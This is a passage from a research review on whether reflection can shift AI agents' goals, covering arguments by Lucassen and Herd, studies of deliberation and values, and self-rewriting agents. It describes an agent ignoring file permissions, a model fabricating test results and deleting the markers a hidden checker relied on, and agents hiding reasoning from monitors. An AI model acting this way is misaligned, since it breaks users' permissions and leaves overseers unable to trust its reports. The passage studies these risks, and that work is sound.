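Reading the log has a 10% chance of leading to a repair, while rerunning the program on the data file that made it crash has a 60% chance. If the agent reconsidered level 3, it would choose to rerun the program, so under the criterion it should abandon the log, which is how the skill is supposed to work.

The agent then discovers that the data file is in a folder it has no permission to open. Reconsidering level 3 changes nothing, because the permissions rule out the better method. Reconsidering level 2 changes nothing either, because the user still wants the repair. But suppose that, at level 1, training has produced a system that values only finished repairs. Keeping to the permissions is then worth 0.1 repairs, and ignoring them is worth 0.6. Reconsidering level 1 would therefore change the agent's priority, so by the criterion it should step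 back from level 2, and it drops the constraint just as it dropped the error log.

If the top level instead counts a breach of permission as a loss equal to five repairs, ignoring the permissions is worth −4.4. Reconsidering would leave the constraint in place, so by the criterion it isn't worth doing. The habit of stepping back therefore gives the top-level objective more control over what the agent does. This is good or bad depending on the objective, but the habit doesn't itself create a bad one.

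The first version of the agent is an example of suboptimality alignment, because its bad objective stays hidden only until it reconsiders level 2. Until then, it could pass every test of its behaviour. Unlike ordinary incompetence, this problem gets worse as the agent reasons better, so training that seems only to make the agent more efficient can also make it less safe. In his post, Lucassen calls alignment that isn't meant to survive this kind of reflection "unreflective alignment". He thinks most current work aims for it, and that this is probably sensible, because alignment that survives unlimited reflection looks very hard to achieve.

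The criterion is hard to apply in practice because a system can't know whether reconsidering would change its mind without doing some of the reconsidering. A trained agent would have to rely on cues, and the most natural cue is failure. One of the possible learned goals that Gillen contributed to Herd's essay is "difficulty-induced reflection". If apparently impossible tasks in training usually required the model to question its assumptions, it may learn to question them whenever it gets stuck, and those assumptions may include some of its moral constraints.

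### Do people step back this far?

Lucassen's post gives several reasons to doubt the threat. The threat depends on four claims all being true: long tasks require stepping back, this skill generalises widely, it then leads to reflection on values, and this reflection causes misalignment. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. He also distrusts arguments that an AI must have some humanlike faculty before it can do a given job.

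His best counterexample is people. They often reconsider how they are doing small tasks. Someone fumbling for a light switch, for example, gives up and uses a phone as a torch. But people often follow a career or a habit for years without asking whether it serves any of their goals, and they still do useful work. If AI systems were like this, developers could get a great deal of research out of them before reflection on values became a problem.

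A commenter on the post answered that people step back after failure, but most life plans are easy enough not to fail visibly. As an example, the commenter had finished a neuroscience degree well after it stopped making sense. The commenter argued that the difficult research developers want AI to do fails completely and often, so it should lead an AI to reconsider much higher-level goals. Lucassen wanted to reply that failures in his own alignment research had never made him question whether he should be doing it, but then realised that this wasn't true. He still didn't think the objection ruled out unreflective alignment, because developers would have more attempts at dangerous reflection to catch but could still possibly catch them. The commenter thought it ruled out the approach for large-scale thinking.

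### Thirst and hunger strikes

Another objection is that reasoning about a drive doesn't remove it. A reader of Herd's essay pointed out that people can ask why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Likewise, a language model can reason about the fact that it predicts tokens, but it will still predict them. The reader conceded that instruction-following is not quite as fixed, but argued that developers have used enormous amounts of computation to instil it, and have perhaps shaped models towards it more thoroughly than anything shapes a human brain towards a particular thought.

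Herd replied with the example of hunger strikers, who still feel hungry but have reasoned their way to a goal that matters more to them. Some have died for it. An agent can be wrong about its underlying drives and still act for a long time on the goals it believes it has. This reply is compatible with the objection, which is about whether the drive survives rather than what the agent does. The agent's behavior matters more for alignment. But hunger strikes are rare, and according to the reader nearly all strikers still drink. The example therefore shows that an explicit goal can override a deep drive, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen.

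The comparison with predicting tokens is weaker than the one with thirst. A model that predicts tokens can produce a plan to obey its user or a plan to ignore them, so the permanence of that drive doesn't make the model safe. Instruction-following is a better candidate for a safe, permanent drive, but it is uncertain what exactly the model learned to follow. In training, text that looked like an instruction nearly always was one, and it came from a source the model was supposed to obey. A tendency to obey people would therefore have looked the same as a tendency to act on instruction-like text, just as the maze agent's preference for doors looked the same as a preference for red things. The reader accepted that a model might learn the wrong proxy for following instructions or find a creative way to misread them. Herd changed "changing goals" to "re-interpreting goals" in much of his essay,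 so the two now disagree less than they did at first.

Herd also doubts that training on long tasks would protect the original goal. An agent that changes its goal halfway through a task fails and gets a low reward, so training discourages this. But the pressure weakens as the behaviour becomes rare. If it occurs in one response in a thousand, and the training algorithm samples 16 responses to each problem, fewer than 2% of problems include an example to discourage. Training therefore suppresses the behaviour about as much as the training tasks require, which leaves little margin for situations in deployment that encourage it more. And because the tasks set many different goals, the agent learns to persist with whatever goal it has for the length of a task.

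### Would a good character survive?

Herd questions the more hopeful view that a well-disposed model will choose good goals however long it thinks. People mostly do; a kind ten-year-old rarely grows up to be a sadist. But Herd thinks this comparison misleads, because people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reason and influence which new goals appeal to them. He thinks language models lack these mechanisms, and that their apparent values are habits, which may lose their force once a model concludes that its real goals are different. He suggests that a better comparison is a brilliant child raised in a cult, whose values at four are a weaker guide to their values at twenty.

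This conclusion may not follow, because a model judges its arguments with the same network that its alignment training shaped. A model trained to be kind may therefore find the unkind interpretation of its goals unconvincing. Herd accepts that nice models will tend towards nice goals, but counts this as one influence among several. The disagreement is about how strong that influence remains when the argument is long and the situation is unlike anything in training. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* adds that a huge amount of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is nothing like the way a person learns, and so doesn't expect the resulting character to resemble a human with the same quirks. It grants that Claude has kept a somewhat similar character through such training so far.

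A model might also decide that it has no top-level goals and carry on as before. Herd thinks this is possible but unstable. Sooner or later, the model's current goal will be to pursue something as well as it can, and a model with memory may realise that doing so means making that goal permanent. Herd has since described his whole argument as "a definite maybe".

### Quadratics, slot machines and card games

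Lucassen and colleagues tried to measure two things that would make the threat more serious: stepping back according to the CPC criterion, and preference instability, which is the tendency of a system's preferences to change when it reflects on them. They tested GPT-4-era models, which are now several generations old, so the study is best read as an early attempt to find out what could be measured.

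They used two simple problems to study stepping back. In one, models worked on quadratic equations, where a method such as factoring can fail and a solver should switch to another. According to the paper, none of the equations could be factored, but some of the examples it shows can be. A solver looking for whole-number factors should give up on $x^2-5x+5=0$, but the left side of $x^2-5x+6=0$ is $(x-2)(x-3)$, so a model that keeps trying to factor that equation isn't failing to step back.

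The other was a bandit problem with three slot machines. A player who has been using one machine should switch when another looks more promising. Having only three options keeps the setting simple, but switching doesn't always mean the player has changed their mind about which machine is best, since good players also explore.

Lucassen and colleagues report in their abstract that larger and more capable models did more CPC-based stepping back. This result fits the claim that the skill comes with general ability, but it doesn't test whether the skill reaches the top of the stack, because both problems involve only methods for achieving a goal set by someone else. Herd makes the same criticism and adds that the models of early 2024 were probably not capable enough for a more direct test.

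The third experiment was about preferences. Lucassen's post had argued that reflection changes a system's values by exposing conflicts among them. He imagined giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty clash, and making it think until it had settled on a consistent set of values. He expected it mostly to refuse. If it did choose, he thought the outcome would depend on the relative strengths of heuristics that aren't humanlike, and would surprise people. (The commenter who raised the point about failure found this the weakest part of the post, and thought that values go wrong because they generalise badly from training, with no need for an internal conflict.)

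The experiment used a much milder version of such a conflict. Models stated preferences among cards from Dominion, a game in which players build decks. There were 50 sets of cards and six prompts. The researchers looked for cycles, such as preferring Village to Smithy, Smithy to Market, and Market to Village. No ranking fits all three choices, so a model must reverse at least one to be consistent. GPT-4 always chose to remove the cycles.

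### Fewer cycles, less stability?

The abstract concludes that preference instability increases with scale and capability. But GPT-4's preferences contained fewer cycles than those of weaker models, which seems to contradict this. The two findings are consistent only if "instability" refers to how a model responds to cycles rather than how many it has. On that reading, GPT-4 is unstable because it does not leave the few it finds alone, while a weaker model with many cycles is stable if it does nothing about them.

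The threat depends on both how often a model's preferences conflict and how often it resolves those conflicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak model has cycles in 40 of the 50 sets and removes them from half of those sets, while a strong model has cycles in 10 sets and removes them all. The weak model then changes its preferences in 20 sets and the strong one in only 10. So even if a strong model always removes its cycles, that doesn't establish that a model's preferences will change more as it becomes more capable. If cycles kept getting rarer, reflection would change fewer preferences.

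The number of cycles is also a poor measure of conflict, because noise produces cycles too. A model that answered at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three cards. A better model may have fewer cycles just because it knows the game and its answers vary less. A model with no cycles can still have the wrong preferences, or preferences that would change for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar situation.

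The experiment does illustrate well how little the old preferences determine the new ones. Reversing any one of the three choices breaks the cycle between Village, Smithy and Market, and each reversal puts a different card at the top. This hardly matters in a card game, but if the conflict were between helping a user and protecting other people, the way a model resolved it could determine how it behaved from then on. So the readiness to remove cycles is worth watching, even though GPT-4's choices about cards are weak evidence that it would revise anything important, or do so unprompted.

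In September 2025, Herd wrote that this was the only experimental study he had found that directly approached the problem, and that newer models would allow a more direct one. He suggested having one model press another with questions and paradoxes about its goals, to imitate the longer reasoning that future systems might do on their own.

### Keeping the question closed

Developers could try to train models not to reason about their top-level goals. Herd thinks this might work for a while, but he expects it to fail eventually. Developers also want a model to reason well about subgoals and about what a user meant, which takes nearly the same skills, so the training would have to produce a model that reasons very well in general but not about itself. He also doubts that developers in a race would do the training thoroughly enough, since a single lapse might be enough to defeat it in an agent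 with memory.

A less ambitious proposal in the comments on Lucassen's post is to train an agent to notice recent, low-level mistakes quickly, but leave it slow to notice mistakes high in the stack. When it got stuck on one of those, someone would restart it. Another commenter objected that an agent unable to notice its old mistakes could handle only moderately hard problems. The objection seems right for the research that developers most want from AI, though the limitation might be acceptable for routine work.

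The opposite approach is to raise the question during training. In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), Herd proposes giving models strong arguments that their real goal isn't what they thought, or that they should copy their weights outside the developer's control, and then rewarding the conclusions developers want. Developers would then train directly on the decisions that matter instead of guessing how good behaviour on small tasks generalises. He thinks this could work if the lesson is consistent with the rest of the model's training. If it isn't, the lesson is effectively a lie, and a good reasoner may recognise it as one. In his extreme example, developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason superbly, then teach it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. He would expect the system to decide that this conclusion was mistaken.

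The proposal also makes a model harder to test. A reader of the proposal commented that Anthropic seemed to have done something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this had made the model better at recognising when it was being tested. Herd hadn't realised this and agreed that it was bad news. A developer who trains on the most important decisions can no longer use the same kind of decision to find out what the model would do unprompted. The midtraining that Li and colleagues tested may partly avoid this problem, since it teaches a model about its intended values through documents. They report that it substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents.

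Developers can also check a model's thinking as it works. Herd's *System 2 Alignment* suggests having a fresh copy of the model review plans before the agent uses a tool or updates its goals or memory, with more scrutiny for more important decisions. This review can help even if the agent's chain of thought doesn't reveal all its reasoning. Checking memory updates looks especially useful, because memory can make one odd conclusion last. In the earlier example, a reviewer that caught 90% of harmful conclusions before the agent stored them would reduce the chance of a lasting one over 5,000 tasks from 39% to about 5%. This estimate assumes that the reviewer's misses are random, but a copy of the same model might well find the same arguments persuasive and miss the harmful conclusions they lead to.

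Herd expects these measures to delay dangerous reasoning but not to prevent it indefinitely. Companies will cut costs, and some implementations will have bugs. A sufficiently capable agent will also realise that its reasoning is monitored, and may learn to write acceptable justifications while doing its actual reasoning where nobody can read it.

Lucassen's post proposes a simple test for this. A model has to find the prime factors of 20, but software blocks every mention of a factor that isn't prime, such as 10. A model that doesn't notice the interference might write that half of 20 is 12 and get the wrong answer. Another might notice that it can't write "10", spell it out as "ten" and continue. The ability to notice and work around the block helps the second model with the arithmetic, but it would also make the model harder to keep away from a forbidden thought. Lucassen also wanted to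 know whether blocking such thoughts for a long time would hurt a model's performance on long tasks, since the block might interfere with the ability to step back that those tasks require.

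## Do language models' values change when they deliberate?

Language models sometimes give different answers about values after they deliberate, but the differences are usually small and don't show that the models' goals have changed. Researchers typically run the same model with and without reasoning and compare what it writes. This tests one part of Herd's argument, that thinking can move a model away from the values it would otherwise express. It doesn't test whether a model will start to question its top-level goal, because the researchers set the tasks and the models reason only about how to respond.

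A model's answers, actions and goals can change separately. Suppose the repair agent rates the importance of file permissions at 5 out of 5 when it answers directly and at 4 after thinking. Its answer has changed, but it may still never open a forbidden file. If it does open one after thinking, its action has changed, though perhaps only because it wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. Its goal has changed only if it gives permissions less weight even when it knows the rules, across different tasks, and after the original chain of thought is gone.

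A questionnaire can show only that an agent's answers have changed. To show that its actions have changed, an experimenter needs a task with files the agent can actually open. To show that its goal has changed, the experimenter needs several such tasks, and must hold the agent's beliefs constant and remove the original reasoning.

### Thinking before a questionnaire

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and priorities. They put each question in 625 different contexts, or about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores on the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and benevolence. To measure the effect of deliberation, they compared the models' direct answers with the answers the models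 gave when the same questions were followed by "Let's think step by step".

On average, reasoning raised scores for hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered scores for power by 0.014. These shifts are small compared with the one in another of the study's experiments, where a prompt designed to raise one small model's power score moved it from 0.44 to 0.85.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards self-enhancement (personal success and status) and conservation (order, tradition and security). The evidence for self-enhancement is mixed. Its two core values in Schwartz's theory are achievement and power, and achievement rose but power fell. Hedonism, which rose the most, lies between self-enhancement and openness to change. Hedonism and achievement had the two largest gains, so any increases in the conservation values must have been smaller than 0.047.

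Reasoning also changed how much the context affected the answers. The contexts varied four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels. For each value and each kind of pressure, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve

$$|\Delta v| \approx |\chi|\,p-\gamma p^2,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the value's score and $p$ is the strength of the pressure. The coefficient $\chi$ measures how strongly the score responds to mild pressure, and $\gamma$ measures how far the response levels off as the pressure grows.

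When models reasoned before answering, their responsiveness to economic, normative and hierarchical prompts fell by 10–14%, while their responsiveness to prompts about risk rose by 13%. For example, mild economic pressure that moved a score by 0.20 when a model answered directly would move it by about 0.17 or 0.18 after reasoning. The overall measure of responsiveness fell from 1.58 to 1.39. This is a drop of 12%, not the 8% stated in the paper, and it matches the ratio of 0.88 given elsewhere in the paper.

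Lower responsiveness could be good or bad. A model should probably ignore a manager's rank when judging whether a plan is honest, but it should notice that a user is short of money before recommending an expensive option. The survey scores don't distinguish between these cases.

The direction of the shift is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning moved models trained to follow instructions towards the human average, while models without that training moved less consistently. But they measured these directions on a two-dimensional map of the ten scores. The mapping method is good at keeping similar profiles close together but much less reliable at preserving distances and angles.

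The size of the effect also depended on the questions. Zhang and colleagues predicted from the survey results that chain of thought would shift two of a small Llama model's values, universalism and security, by about as much as those values differ between countries. On prompts from a separate safety dataset, the shifts were only 0.048 and 0.024, so neither prediction held. If reasoning had given the model a new and stable set of values, the shift should have carried over better to those prompts.

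### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

Adding a line to the prompt changes the model's input as well as its reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) avoided this by keeping the prompt the same and varying thinking through each developer's own setting. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current controversies such as predictive policing. For each scenario, a model gave a yes-or-no verdict and said which ethical framework it had applied, choosing from six options such as utilitarian or deontological. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

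| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three choices of framework disagreed on 4 to 22. Taking the majority removes some of this noise, but two batches of answers from the same mode would still differ a little. The study didn't compare two such batches, so it is hard to say how much of a 6% or 9% change is due to thinking. The framework also has more ways to change by chance, because it has six options and the verdict has two.

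The models also did very different amounts of thinking. Claude averaged 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts are little evidence of what longer deliberation would do. But the amount of thinking can't fully explain why some models changed more verdicts than others, since Gemini used about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Gemini's "off" setting, however, still allowed minimal thinking. Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases, such as the trolley problem, and a model that has learned the standard answer may not need to deliberate.

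Madur also asked whether thinking makes different models agree more. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of this rise may be regression to the mean, since scenarios picked because the models disagreed on one run will tend to show less disagreement on the next, with or without thinking. Agreement could not rise on the other 79 scenarios, where all the models had agreed, and in four of them one model dissented after thinking. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Madur treats the convergence as only suggestive because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

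Thinking may have made some verdicts more even-handed. Each of ten sets of scenarios described the same case three times, varying a personal detail such as nationality, religion or age. Without thinking, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three sets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen in two each. With thinking, each model was inconsistent in one. Fewer arbitrary differences would be an improvement in judgement rather than a change in values, but the evidence is a difference of only one or two sets per model.

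### When the judgement changes but the decision doesn't

A model can change its moral judgement without changing what it recommends. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. Models rated how responsible B was for the behaviour, for the disease and for going without a transplant. In related scenarios, the models chose whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random.

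Thinking raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven models that could answer with thinking on or off. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash, the average increase was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale, far larger than anything in the values survey. But the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random in both modes, and if anything, thinking made them do so more often. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that thinking makes models harsher towards patients like B, and wrongly expected B to lose the kidney more often.

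In the original human study, by contrast, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to A. The models' choices may still be consistent with their ratings. The models rated the unfairness of deciding based on B's behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. Holding B responsible is compatible with the view that responsibility shouldn't determine who gets treatment. Most of the written reasoning that combined a high rating with a random choice contained this argument, although written reasoning may not reveal what produced the choice.

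Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable commitment to fairness. That is plausible, but one exception shows that the medical facts also matter. Without thinking, Claude Haiku decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but it chose A in 85% of trials when the patients needed a hip replacement. In the hip scenario, smoking hadn't caused B's condition but would complicate recovery from surgery, which gave the model a medical reason to prefer A. A large change in a decision may therefore come from a new fact rather than a new value, so an experimenter who wants to detect changed values has to check whether deliberation also changed what the model believes about the case.

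These were also hypothetical decisions. The model was playing a participant in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on its answer.

### Advice that departs from stated values

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) came closer to measuring actions in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* by studying the advice models give users. They use "pseudo-deliberation" to mean reasoning that invokes the values a model endorses without making its response consistent with them. They collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each one, they first asked the model which of Schwartz's ten values it should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. The model then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of written reasoning. Other language models identified which values each reply supported, and a score measured how well these matched the model's stated values. A perfect match scores 1, and random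 labels score about 0.3.

On the same 500 requests, reasoning lowered the score from 0.453 to 0.415 for GPT-4o, from 0.477 to 0.432 for a small Llama model, and from 0.442 to 0.399 for the similarly small Qwen3-8B. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.477 to 0.498. The direct replies weren't far above chance, so the three declines removed between 23% and 31% of those models' advantage over random labels.

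Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation while reasoning and then left them out of its advice, whereas it was more likely to keep security and universalism. They suggest that training may have taught the model to leave out considerations that sound self-interested. But a good adviser also considers things and then rejects them, so omitting a value isn't always a failure.

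The lower scores have other possible explanations. The study compared both replies with a single, separately collected statement of the model's values. If reasoning changed those values, the second reply could fit the new values and still match the old statement less well. For example, a model might say that a user's ambition deserves encouragement, then realise while reasoning that the user is exhausted and advise rest. The score would fall, although the model may simply have understood the problem better. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to ask the model for its values again after it had reasoned.

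The scoring also counts a value as neutral if the reply doesn't mention it. A model can endorse six values on a checklist, but short advice may have room for only two. If the four-step format produced more focused replies, the match would get worse even if the model's values hadn't changed. The language models that did the scoring agreed with human annotators reasonably well but far from perfectly.

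Rakshit and colleagues then tried to repair the mismatch in GPT-4o. When a group of language models compared the direct reply with the stated values and rewrote it up to twice, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577. When the models revised the reasoning instead and GPT-4o wrote a new reply from it, the score rose only from 0.432 to 0.444. Part of the larger gain may be spurious, because the same scoring method guided the rewriting and judged the result. Human judges who didn't know which reply was which provide some independent support. Excluding ties, they preferred the rewritten replies to the originals about two-thirds of the time, and the replies from revised reasoning in 57–60% of comparisons.

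### Checking a draft against written principles

Deliberation seems to work better when a model has a draft to examine and an explicit standard to apply. In Bell, Zhang and colleagues' *Reflect* (2026), a model receives a list of principles and writes a reply that should follow them. It then scores its reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score is below 3, the model critiques and revises the reply.

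Bell and colleagues tested three models on 500 prompts from each of two safety datasets, using twelve principles for one dataset and ten for the other. The principles included unusual demands that the models' training was unlikely to have covered, such as avoiding a human-centred point of view. GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The table gives the average share of replies that violated a principle, before and after the self-check.

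| Model | Twelve principles | Ten principles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

The first reply in each comparison already had the principles in its prompt, so the improvement comes from the checking and rewriting rather than from the principles alone. Reasoning may not account for all of it, because with the twelve principles the procedure used five times as many tokens as a single reply from GPT-4.1 mini and gave the model a second attempt. Comparing the procedure with a plain rewrite, without scores or a critique, would show how much the deliberation added. The judge seems adequate, since its verdicts on whether a reply violated a principle matched people's in 81–89% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

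The contrast with pseudo-deliberation is smaller than it first appears, because the models in that study reasoned before writing anything and had no standard to meet. Bell and colleagues think that models are better at spotting a violation in a finished reply than at avoiding one. This would also explain why rewriting GPT-4o's advice worked better than revising its reasoning.

More checking doesn't always improve replies. When Bell and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, only 0.27% of its first replies violated a principle. Their own procedure reduced this to 0.20%. A more elaborate one, adapted from earlier work on self-correction, used 28 times as many tokens as a single reply and left 0.60% of replies in violation after one cycle. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but unnecessary revision can spoil a good reply, much as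 extra editing sometimes broke the coding agents' correct patches.

The same method can test, in a limited way, whether reasoning can lead a model to abandon its trained values. Bell and colleagues replaced the principle of harmlessness with one of *harmfulness* and ran the procedure on 500 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The tone became more combative, but the researchers read the replies and found that the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. The average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. This is some evidence that a model's trained values can withstand a short round of reasoning aimed against them. Herd is concerned about much longer reasoning, in which the model reaches the new principle by itself and finds it convincing.

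In all the experiments described so far, any change could disappear when the conversation ended. Bell and colleagues also produced a lasting change by training GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 of its revised replies. Without any principles in the prompt, the trained model averaged 4.60 on the twelve principles, compared with 1.68 for the original. The model did not make this change itself, and its new behaviour could reflect a habit of writing in a certain style as easily as a new goal.

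When Bell and colleagues put their trained models back through the self-checking procedure, the final replies could be worse than an ordinary model's. One explanation they offer is that the trained models had learned a habit of naming the principles, so their drafts passed the self-check even when they didn't follow the principles. The self-check is a meta-level process because it decides whether the model should keep working on a reply. If this explanation is right, the self-check had come to select for replies that sounded principled.

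## What happens when a system rewrites itself?

When a system rewrites itself, each new version inherits the changes that the selection process rewarded, which may include some that raise a score without improving the work. Most self-rewriting systems repeatedly propose a change to their instructions or code, test the changed version, keep or discard the change, and start again from the version they kept. A bad conclusion can therefore become the starting point for the next change, whereas in the studies of deliberation it could disappear when the conversation ended.

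Objectives enter this loop in several places. Suppose the repair agent rewrites its standing instructions after each batch of jobs. The proposer suggests changes, so it limits what the evaluator can choose. If it only suggests ways to finish sooner, even a perfect evaluator can't select an instruction to be more careful. The evaluator determines which suggestions survive, so if it scores them by how few error messages appear, it will favour an instruction to hide the messages. The stopping rule determines how long the loop runs, which matters even when the evaluator is good. If every round includes one harmful suggestion and the evaluator wrongly passes 2% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18% after 10 rounds and 87% after 100.

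A system can also rewrite parts of the loop. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had a single language model play text-based games and rewrite the software around it, including its prompts, tools and memory. The model could also rewrite its strategy for choosing which versions to build on and which to keep. It could not change the code that ran this strategy, the scoring, or the division between training and test tasks. On four moderately difficult sets of games, average progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points. On the much harder game NetHack, it didn't rise at all, which Zhou attributes to the model's limited ability and to scores that gave it too little information. So even a system that can rewrite how it chooses changes still depends on the quality of a fixed score.

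### Proof or a benchmark score

The strictest way to evaluate a rewrite is to require a proof. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If the proof system is sound, no accepted change can make the machine worse by that measure.

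The drawback is that the machine must reject every improvement it can't prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that there are infinitely many such improvements. They use a simple measure, on which a program succeeds if it eventually stops and prints 1. To prove that a new program is an improvement, the machine must also prove that the old one doesn't succeed. The old program may fail by running forever, and no proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

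Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict can both accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program prints 0, and someone proposes a replacement that works as follows:

1. It runs the check on itself.
2. If the check approves it, it prints 0.
3. If the check rejects it, it prints 1.

The check is wrong whether it approves or rejects the replacement, because the replacement is no better if approved and an improvement if rejected. Adding randomness to the check doesn't solve the problem, and keeping the check secret only makes such a replacement harder to write.

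The mathematics is mostly classical, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, and it concerns the worst case. A time limit removes this particular trap. If the check tests each candidate for up to a minute, a candidate that has to run the whole check first can't finish in time. The check can then be perfectly reliable, but only about what programs do within a minute.

A proof also guarantees nothing about whether the utility function is right, any more than Everitt and colleagues' theorem did.

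For systems built on language models, it is infeasible to prove that a change will help. A tool for running tests may help a coding agent in the set-up it was designed for but confuse an agent in another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system started with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and edit files, and kept an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few children. The parent studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code to produce a child. The system then ran the child on the benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

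After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes or when each agent could build only on the latest version.

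The gains seem to generalize beyond one benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. However, these tests measure coding, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection could amplify misalignment if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety. They prevented the agents from changing the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, ran everything in isolated environments, and reported no sign of harmful behaviour.

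A side experiment produced a clear case of objective hacking, in which a system raises its score without solving the problem. The underlying language model tended to make up tool results when its context grew very long. In one log, it generated a report of six passing tests without having run any. To catch this, the researchers made the agent's software add markers to the record of every real tool call. A hidden checker then searched the model's text for copies of those markers, which would indicate a made-up call.

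One line of agents made real progress and reached a score of 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction not to alter them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The researchers discovered this by reading the changed code. They also found that such hacking was more common when the agents could see how the checker worked.

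This is one case, and it doesn't show what the model was trying to do. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a move to a more structured log format, so the model may have been tidying up. The evaluator would have given the edit a perfect score whatever the model intended. As with EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic, the selection process rewarded something other than the intended objective, which could happen without the model having a bad goal.

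### Models that edit their own prompts

In Stroganov (2026), *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, the models also set their own standard of success. Each model began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a language model reads before a conversation. It drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted the draft or wrote another. It could also declare that it had converged, meaning no further change would help. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

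The study tested six models in three modes, with three runs of each combination, for 54 runs in total. In freedom mode, the model had no assigned goal. In happiness mode, it had to make itself happier, and in improvement mode, it had to make itself better by its own definition. The table gives the number of runs in which each model declared convergence, and the share of its drafts that it rejected.

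| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 3.6% |

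The Claude models always stopped, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one of the other eight runs to 101 rounds, and it still didn't stop.

Stroganov concludes that stopping depended more on the model than on the mode. That is clearly true of the Claude models, but the mode had a large effect on the other four, which stopped in 9 of 12 freedom runs, 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs. Each model had only three runs per mode, and GPT-4o was about a year older than the next oldest model, so it is hard to say what caused the differences. Rejecting drafts explains only part of the pattern, since Gemini rejected nearly half of its drafts but rarely stopped.

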